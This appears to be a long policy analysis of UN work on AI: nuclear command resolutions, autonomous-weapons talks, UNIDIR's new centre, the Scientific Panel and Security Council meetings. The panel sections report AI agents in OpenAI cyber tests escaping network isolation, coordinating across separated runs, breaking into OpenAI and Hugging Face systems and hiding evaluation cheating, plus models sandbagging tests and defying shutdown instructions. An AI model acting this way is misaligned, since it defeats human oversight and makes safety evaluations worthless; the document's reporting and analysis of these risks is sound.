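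The CTBTO, which monitors for nuclear tests, has 306 stations around the world. Its NET-VISA program uses machine learning to pick out possible tests from the stations' data more quickly and accurately. Besides exposing secret tests, monitoring can help calm a crisis. In October 2024, when earthquakes in Iran set off rumours of a nuclear test, the network helped dispel them.

If the IAEA's software wrongly flags a video, an inspector loses some time. Missing a theft would be far more serious, but inspectors don't rely on video alone, since they also count material and check seals. They also have more time than nuclear commanders, who may have to decide within minutes whether to start a war.

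### What the General Assembly voted for

Mexico proposed the resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the final text, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own, and asked them to tell other states, voluntarily, how they carry out those policies. "Demands" is strong language for a nonbinding resolution, and the Assembly did not set up any way to check what states do.

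The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed countries voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, and China abstained. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, pointed out that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the text or abstained, but still thought the resolution had created a useful place to keep discussing the subject.

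The United States, France and the United Kingdom had already promised human control in some form, in wording they chose themselves, so these votes do not show that the opponents want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers had reason to dislike that the resolution would let the whole Assembly set the standard, and that its demand covers entire command systems, which contain plenty of routine automation. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

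The request for published policies would matter most where governments now reveal little. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that China and India have released limited official information about their nuclear command structures, while the United States has historically published a great deal, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026).

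American opposition was also part of a wider change in policy. In 2024 the United States supported the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain. Only Russia and North Korea opposed it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Donald Trump then returned to office, and in September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Later that year the United States voted against the follow-up resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* focuses on the American and Russian opposition.

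Russia has been more consistent. In 2023 it complained that the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons would undermine the expert group already discussing them in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia can block decisions in that group but not in the Assembly, which may partly explain why it prefers Geneva.

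The majorities have been large, but what followed was mostly more reports and meetings.

| Year | Subject | For, against, abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164, 5, 8 (in committee) | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166, 3, 15 | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
| 2024 | AI in the military domain | 165, 2, 6 (in committee) | A report on military AI other than autonomous weapons |
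| 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | An informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118, 9, 44 | A place on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 |

According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the three-day June exchange was the first UN gathering on military AI in general. States and non-governmental organisations discussed the subject but did not negotiate.

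The First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, produced its clearest AI result of autumn 2026 on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That recovered most of the support lost in the committee since 2023, when it stood at 164 votes. Support fell to 161 in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and to 156 in 2025, when Austria led the text, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

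That autumn, the committee approved Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, but China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Jiji Press, in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), also noted that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty's review conference had ended in May without consensus.

At a UN conference in early December on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 countries called for nuclear weapons to stay fully under human control and warned about AI in command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

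### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI. An autonomous weapon can still be under control. For example, a drone that hunts for tanks in a small area for an hour may do exactly what its commander intended.

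The laws of war already require forces using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Countries disagree about whether these rules are enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks they are not, because users may be unable to predict or limit what an autonomous weapon does. It wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

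Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons, and the existing ones cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2013 the parties agreed to start informal talks on autonomous weapons. The campaigners who came to the UN in October 2015 wanted formal talks, which began in 2017. The parties did not ask their expert group to draft the elements of an instrument until 2023, and they did not decide then whether it would be binding.

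The group then spent much of 2025 debating wording. According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, because it was in the group's mandate. The word could affect which weapons the rules cover, since some autonomous weapons might injure people or destroy equipment without being designed to kill. Delegates also debated "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase that would allow different amounts of control in different situations.

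In September 2026 the group finally agreed on a text, with the Netherlands overseeing the talks. The text set out possible elements of an instrument and left its legal status open. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who was also chairing the talks on biological weapons, told reporters that "diplomats are very slow," according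 to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because, the conference president said, some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form.

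Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, who had briefed diplomats about superintelligence in 2015, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking for a 14th year. The decision is a step beyond drafting possible elements, but any party can block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

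### How much the consensus rule explains

The convention's parties decide by consensus, as in the talks on biological weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations on a treaty, and considers it the main reason for the lack of progress. Even when nobody blocks a proposal, the need for consensus leads its supporters to weaken the text in advance to keep the most reluctant country on board. That country can then gain further concessions by letting time run out.

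Countries that want a treaty have other options. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the convention, the Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference if at least 65 parties agree to a written proposal for a new protocol. The conference would be open to all states. The General Assembly could also start treaty talks by a majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, which may have been enough for either route.

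They have held back mainly because a treaty without the countries that make the weapons might achieve little. The best precedents are the bans on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which governments negotiated outside the convention after it had failed to produce strong enough rules. China, Russia and the United States joined neither. Supporters of this approach argue that a ban still makes a weapon less acceptable and pressures allies and manufacturers. The landmine ban did have these effects for many years. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which suggests that such pressure weakens when countries feel threatened. Autonomous weapons are probably a harder case than mines, because armies expect much more from them.

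The consensus rule therefore explains why this forum is slow, but it is a less convincing explanation for the lack of any treaty, since a majority could have negotiated one elsewhere years ago.

### UNIDIR's centre and forum

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchange on military AI, UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Switzerland and Pakistan helped host a briefing before the launch, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026).

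Geiss argued in UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) that many people were working on AI governance but their efforts were poorly connected. UNIDIR's new centre is meant to provide continuity between the UN's short meetings through research, discussion and training. It is partly a new name for the institute's existing AI work, which it brings together. Its planned research covers the spread of dangerous technology and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. UNIDIR also lists weapons of mass destruction among the centre's subjects, so the centre could study the overlap between AI and CBRN risks, which UNICRI's AI centre has largely not addressed.

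The centre's forum followed in New York on 22 October. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups can take part as institutions. The forum can't bind states or restrict weapons, as Arab48's *تحذيرات من فقدان السيطرة البشرية* (2026) notes. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, Geiss announced three projects for the forum: guidelines for industry, a shared vocabulary and work on misuse by armed groups.

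UNIDIR is writing the industry guidelines with the UN human rights office. They will cover companies' choices about design, training data, testing and support after delivery, which affect how reliable a military system is. The guidelines will be voluntary, so a company could endorse them without changing its practices, but defence ministries could give them some force by writing them into contracts. UNIDIR hopes they will help governments buy AI responsibly. The contributors include Microsoft, Hitachi America, a Japanese defence technology foundation and others who asked UNIDIR not to name them.

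The vocabulary project covers words such as "autonomy", "safety" and "security", which governments use in different ways. Translation adds to the confusion because Russian and Chinese normally use one word for both safety and security, so a delegate who agrees to work on "AI safety" may have cyberattacks in mind. Shared definitions would help to clear up such misunderstandings, but they would do less for disputes like the one over "lethal", where countries may understand the word and still want different rules.

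Geiss said early research suggests that armed groups already use AI for planning, operations and logistics. UNIDIR is studying this with UNITAR, a UN training institute, according to Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg*. These uses are a long way from building a nuclear or biological weapon. Governments that disagree about their own weapons may find it easier to cooperate against such groups.

### Money from all five nuclear powers

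The Associated Press reported that Geiss told reporters the centre has money from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Berliner Zeitung understood him to mean that the five countries are donors to the institute, UNIDIR, as a whole. They gave UNIDIR little in 2025.

Their participation matters more than the money. UNIDIR can invite American, Russian and Chinese officials to the same meeting, and none of them can dismiss it as a rival's project. It can also talk to officials in their capitals. UNIDIR reported that Geiss presented the new centre in Beijing to the foreign ministry's disarmament department and to a vice minister of the Communist Party's international department. These contacts are especially valuable on nuclear command, because outsiders can learn little about it from published documents.

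They also give UNIDIR something to lose. A report that named the country with the weakest human control over its early warning system would be very useful, but that country might stop answering questions or sending officials to meetings. Four of the five voted against resolution 80/23, so even a paper urging the five to do what the Assembly asked would put the institute at odds with most of them. Researchers might avoid such subjects without being told to, more for fear of losing access than of losing a small donation.

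There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Geiss has warned publicly about AI in the nuclear domain, which suggests that nuclear-armed donors have not silenced him, although he spoke about the danger in general and did not single out a country. The choice of voluntary guidelines does not prove much either, since UNIDIR has no power to issue binding ones.

Corporate money may be a more immediate problem. Microsoft, one of UNIDIR's donors, is helping to develop guidelines for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR needs such companies' technical knowledge, but it also has a reason not to upset them when the funding environment is "increasingly challenging" (UNIDIR, 2026). It could reduce the conflict of interest by publishing the changes each company asked for, though the contributors who want to remain anonymous would probably object.

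The centre could answer doubts about its independence by comparing how the five nuclear powers use AI in their command systems. Saalman's survey for SIPRI has done this for China, India and the United States.

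## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

UNIDIR treats AI as an international security issue. For civilian AI, the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss it once a year. Neither body can make rules. Within eight months of their appointment, the experts had warned governments that reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI are lacking, and had examined a case in which AI agents broke out of a company's tests.

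### From an advisory body to a resolution

The plan came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended seven measures, beginning with an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the present panel resulted directly from the body's advice. The advisory body also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

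Few governments can judge AI for themselves, which is one reason for wanting shared evidence. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited UN figures showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. Most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up, so they depend on what companies and a few well-equipped states tell them.

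Governments took up both ideas that same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future. They committed to creating the panel, as the UN notes in its account of the panel's origins, and to starting the dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica later led negotiations on the details, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote.

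In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asks the panel for one summary report a year, and for briefs on particular subjects when the panel thinks they are needed. The panel reviews existing research and does not run experiments. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel may tell governments that current tests of AI models are unreliable, but not that they should set up an agency to run better ones.

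The resolution also limits both bodies to the non-military domain, so nuclear command and autonomous weapons are outside the panel's remit.

The Assembly gave the panel little money. UN staff support it "within existing resources", and donors can make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. For the first report, the panel's secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

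### How the 40 members got their seats

The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call, draw up a list of 40 names and send it to the Assembly. He had to look for expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and genders, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. He could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest.

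More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed them, and Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and 34 other countries have one each. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist.

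The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote. This time the United States asked for one, and on 12 February the list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created them pass without a vote.

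Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has addressed the Security Council. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

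### The preliminary report on losing control

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to a UN transcript, Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, using figures through May. The first full report is due in 2027.

The panel's preliminary report discusses loss of control in several chapters, though most of the report covers other subjects, including jobs, farming, languages, children's rights and elections. In the summary, the panel states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut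 down.

The panel starts by noting that companies are giving AI agents longer tasks and more freedom to act. One study found that the length of software tasks the best systems can finish doubles every four to seven months. As agents do more without supervision, their developers have to rely more on tests they ran beforehand.

Those tests are becoming less trustworthy because some models can recognise when they are being tested, and models can also mislead people about their abilities. If a model does badly on a test for a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Unless the developer can tell which happened, the result is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

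AI is also speeding up the development of AI. The panel cited a report that developers use it to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress, which would leave less time to work out how to control AI systems before they become more capable than the people supervising them. At the launch, Bengio called this one plausible scenario among several. He said some researchers believe progress has plateaued, though he saw no evidence of that. He also said people in AI companies had spoken of AI designing its own successors within two years.

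The report gives no probability for any of this. It states only that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The panel's conclusion about control is well founded, but its report cites the evidence for it poorly. The main paragraph on loss of control cites no studies. A later chapter repeats that reliable methods of control are underdeveloped, and cites a theoretical paper from 2015. Better evidence existed by mid-2026, and the panel probably omitted it because the report was written in haste. A sceptical official would have had trouble checking the panel's most serious warning.

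### Little on biological weapons, nothing on nuclear ones

The panel was much less certain about biological misuse. It listed malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood".

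The second half of that judgement is easier to defend than the first, because the chatbot tests of 2025 and the laboratory trial of 2026 produced conflicting results.

The panel named chemical misuse but did not assess it separately, and it did not discuss nuclear weapons. This is partly because its mandate is limited to non-military matters, which the panel took to exclude military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It can study a terrorist group's use of AI to develop a pathogen, but not an army's. This is an awkward gap, since states have far more money and expertise for such work than terrorists do. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could study AI in state programmes, but they have not yet agreed on a scientific body of their own.

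The mandate did not rule out a fuller treatment of terrorism, but the panel had only three months to cover seven broad subjects. Its list of possible topics for later briefs included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not weapons.

### Where the members disagreed

The panel is supposed to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its report names no dissenting members and gives no vote counts. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

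The disagreements described in the report are mostly among other researchers. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten. One study found that young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had fared worse, while a Danish study found almost no effect on employment. Experts also dispute how much AI-generated content influenced particular elections. The report offers no comparable range of views on loss of control, although computer scientists are far from unanimous about how serious the danger is.

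Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". To get 40 people to agree, she said, the members had to build towards the centre, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If so, the warning about control is more impressive than one from a group Bengio picked himself, because members from China, Russia and the United States, among others, accepted it. But a carefully worded sentence can hide considerable disagreement. One member may believe that loss of control is likely within a few years and another that it is a remote possibility, and both could accept that reliable methods are lacking. That difference would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on the problem.

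### The agents that got out of OpenAI's tests

Between May and July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were in cyber security training and tests at OpenAI. They got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and gained unauthorised access, all without a human directing the individual steps.

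The panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, the day before world leaders began their annual debate in New York. The brief drew on disclosures from both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period examined. That is roughly 60 per agent, which suggests sustained coordination more than a few isolated contacts. An agent here is a running copy of a model, so these were not 1,200 different AI systems. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that OpenAI identified two models, one of which it had not yet released.

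Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control, and that all three had now come together in a real system:

1. The agents had a misaligned goal. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, which their developers had not asked them to do.
2. They had the capability to pursue it. Skill at breaking into computer systems was what the evaluation was meant to measure.
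3. Their environment allowed it. The brief found failures in network isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the response.

The brief distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one that pursues the wrong goal may get worse because it plans better ways to reach that goal. The brief traces such goals to training, in which developers reward a model for a high score. The model may learn to get the score without doing the task (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

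A less worrying interpretation is that OpenAI put models trained for hacking into a hacking test, deliberately relaxed their safeguards and failed to isolate them properly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agrees. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), calls neglect of basic cyber security the "default interpretation and immediate lesson".

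The two interpretations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. If poor isolation was the whole problem, OpenAI could fix it with stronger barriers. If training also taught the agents to cheat, more capable agents may get through those barriers too. The concealment is better evidence than the break-in that training taught them to cheat, because a hacking test encourages hacking, but the task didn't call for hiding the results from the evaluator.

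The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its summary of the brief, notes that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones. The incident is evidence that the conditions can occur together outside a laboratory experiment. It is much weaker evidence about whether humans could lose control permanently, because OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control.

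The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cyber security handle dangerous failures, for instance through incident reporting and several layers of safeguards. It presents these methods as options and makes no recommendations. But the UN's own news service reported that the panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted. The press release had encouraged that reading by quoting a panel member, Qinghua Lu, who said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

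Guterres backed the brief the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, between the panel's two publications. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it. Their official summary reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

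Other counts differ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. Tammsaar himself spoke of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants at an event reported by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups. Some counts may have included people who came mainly for the large AI trade and policy summit that immediately followed. All 193 UN member states had the right to attend the Dialogue, but by the co-chairs' count about 30 did not send a delegation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) nevertheless describes it as the first international AI forum at which all 193 sat at the same table.

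The panel's report, which included warnings about control, was on the agenda because the resolution requires the panel to present its findings at the Dialogue. Guterres gave the starkest warning when he told the meeting, according to EEAS, that people alive today might be "the last generation able to set the terms" for living alongside machines.

Many delegations had other priorities. The resolution directs the Dialogue towards development and closing digital divides. Of the seven subjects it lists, only safe AI systems and human oversight are closely related to loss of control. Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included infrastructure, human rights, child protection and unequal access to AI. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and help with building skills.

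This was a reasonable request. A country without reliable electricity or any AI researchers has more immediate problems than a rogue AI agent. It also can't do much about the most capable systems, almost all of which are built by companies in two countries. But this emphasis left the two-day meeting with limited time to discuss the danger the Secretary-General had described.

The Dialogue was not designed to adopt rules. Its formal output was a summary that the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, wrote on their own responsibility. Enterprise DNA, a company blog, reports that participating countries also adopted a child safety pledge. The reported pledge covered harmful content and companion apps for minors and did not address loss of control. Tammsaar thought the platform itself was the main achievement and hoped that coalitions of countries would form to take the work further.

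The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI internationally. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The common understandings would not be binding, but they would be the first text on AI that governments had negotiated through the Dialogue.

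### What the panel cannot see for itself

The panel has acknowledged that it depends heavily on what AI companies disclose. It wrote in July that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel has even less access than those experts, because some governments can legally require certain disclosures and it cannot. Its discussion of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, relied largely on accounts from Anthropic and Mozilla, which had used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

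The panel chose to be current rather than wait for peer-reviewed research. That was probably right, because academic studies in this field are often out of date when they appear. In a paper on the design of such a panel, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that insisting on peer review would rule out the most current information, which companies hold.

The Hugging Face brief had a better basis than the passage on Mythos because its sources had different interests. OpenAI had reason to play down the incident, Hugging Face was the victim and METR was an outsider. But the panel could study the incident only because it had become public. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no other company would have noticed, and the panel would have learned of it only if OpenAI had chosen to report it. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every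 pattern.

The AI panel's defenders can point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such bodies, has no inspectors either. But the lack of inspectors is a bigger limitation for AI, because outsiders can study an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. Climate scientists don't need an oil company's permission to measure the atmosphere.

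A right to inspect would have required a treaty or new national laws, and resolution 79/325 probably would not have passed without a vote if it had tried to create such a right. At the launch, Ressa said that giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, while protecting users' privacy, would help fill the gaps in the evidence. Only governments and the companies can grant that access.

### A mandate that is both broad and narrow

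Before the UN created the panel, the Carnegie Endowment warned that the panel could lose coherence if it covered enough topics to interest every country. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed four fixed working groups. One, on capabilities and risks, would agree on a definition of risk, suggest thresholds and cover loss of control. The Assembly left the panel to set up its own working groups.

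The preliminary report supports some of this concern. It discusses loss of control in four separate places, partly in the same words, and never combines them into a single argument. But a panel that studied only catastrophic risk would probably have lost the support of many of the 117 countries that voted for it. China, for example, wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue".

Thematic briefs can avoid the problem because each can examine one subject closely. The first appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and its topic had not been among the examples in the July report, so the panel can evidently change its plans quickly when something important happens. But the ban on military subjects also applies to briefs, and armies have an obvious interest in an AI agent that breaks into computer systems.

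### Politics in the selection and in the text

The panel has no power to "regulate or stifle" technology, which is what the US delegate warned against. The American complaint of overreach is therefore weak as a description of the panel's powers. It makes more sense as a prediction that the panel's reports will lead to pressure for rules, as many of its supporters hope.

Ukraine's complaint raises the more practical question of whether panel members are independent. Members must declare conflicts of interest throughout their terms, and they promise not to take instructions from any government. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, so outsiders may be unable to judge them. The Assembly also voted on all 40 members at once, so a country that objected to one had to either accept that person or decline to support the other 39.

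Once appointed, the panel's members have more freedom than their counterparts in climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and have fought over the wording, but the panel's findings need no approval from governments or the UN. Bengio said that people who had seen those fights had advised a clean separation, in which scientists establish the facts and the Dialogue deals with what countries want. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

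A journalist from the French news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago. She said that it "didn't work" and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that members remain free to argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. It may be difficult to keep the panel's work separate from its members' advocacy, because readers who dislike Bengio's policy views can use them to dismiss the panel's science. The panel itself has not kept strictly to description. Its July report states that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that rules on liability and incident reporting "need to" take account of them.

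The Carnegie Endowment had recommended the opposite arrangement, with member states deeply involved in the reports, as they are at the IPCC, to give the conclusions political legitimacy. The Assembly's choice let the panel work faster and more freely. It could publish a pointed brief about an American company within weeks, which line-by-line approval by 193 governments would almost certainly have prevented. But because no government has approved anything the panel has written, governments can deny its findings with less awkwardness than if they had approved them word by word.

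## The Security Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council can bind governments, unlike the Scientific Panel, which can only inform them. The Council held four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Its presidency rotates monthly, and the member holding it can call a meeting on a subject of its choice. All four meetings came about this way. None produced a resolution or any other agreed text on AI.

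| Date | Convened by | Chair | Briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | James Cleverly, foreign secretary | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi of Stanford |
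| 23 September 2026 | France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Bengio, now for the Scientific Panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

Council members also hold informal meetings on AI, so some counts are higher. In *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse*, Lautier counts six discussions before the one in 2026.

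### 2023: a danger that leaves little trace

Guterres told the first meeting that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", according to the UN text of his speech. He also said that AI tools can move around the world almost without trace, unlike the nuclear material and chemical and biological agents that the UN already tries to control.

Clark said that an AI system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone produce a biological weapon. He wanted governments to develop reliable tests of what AI systems can do, because rules would be of little use without them. His company's chief executive was still asking the Council for common tests three years later.

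Zeng went further and spoke of human extinction. He warned that nobody had given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, though he did not consider the AI of 2023 truly intelligent. He suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI, but it did not.

China's ambassador said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned governments against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and has held that view at later meetings.

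### 2024: a briefer who saw no existential risk

On 21 October 2024, two months before the second meeting, the Council adopted a presidential statement on science and technology in general. This was the closest it came to an agreed text on AI. Switzerland wrote the statement, which needed the consent of all fifteen members but does not bind anyone. Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, notes that the statement committed members to considering scientific advances more systematically.

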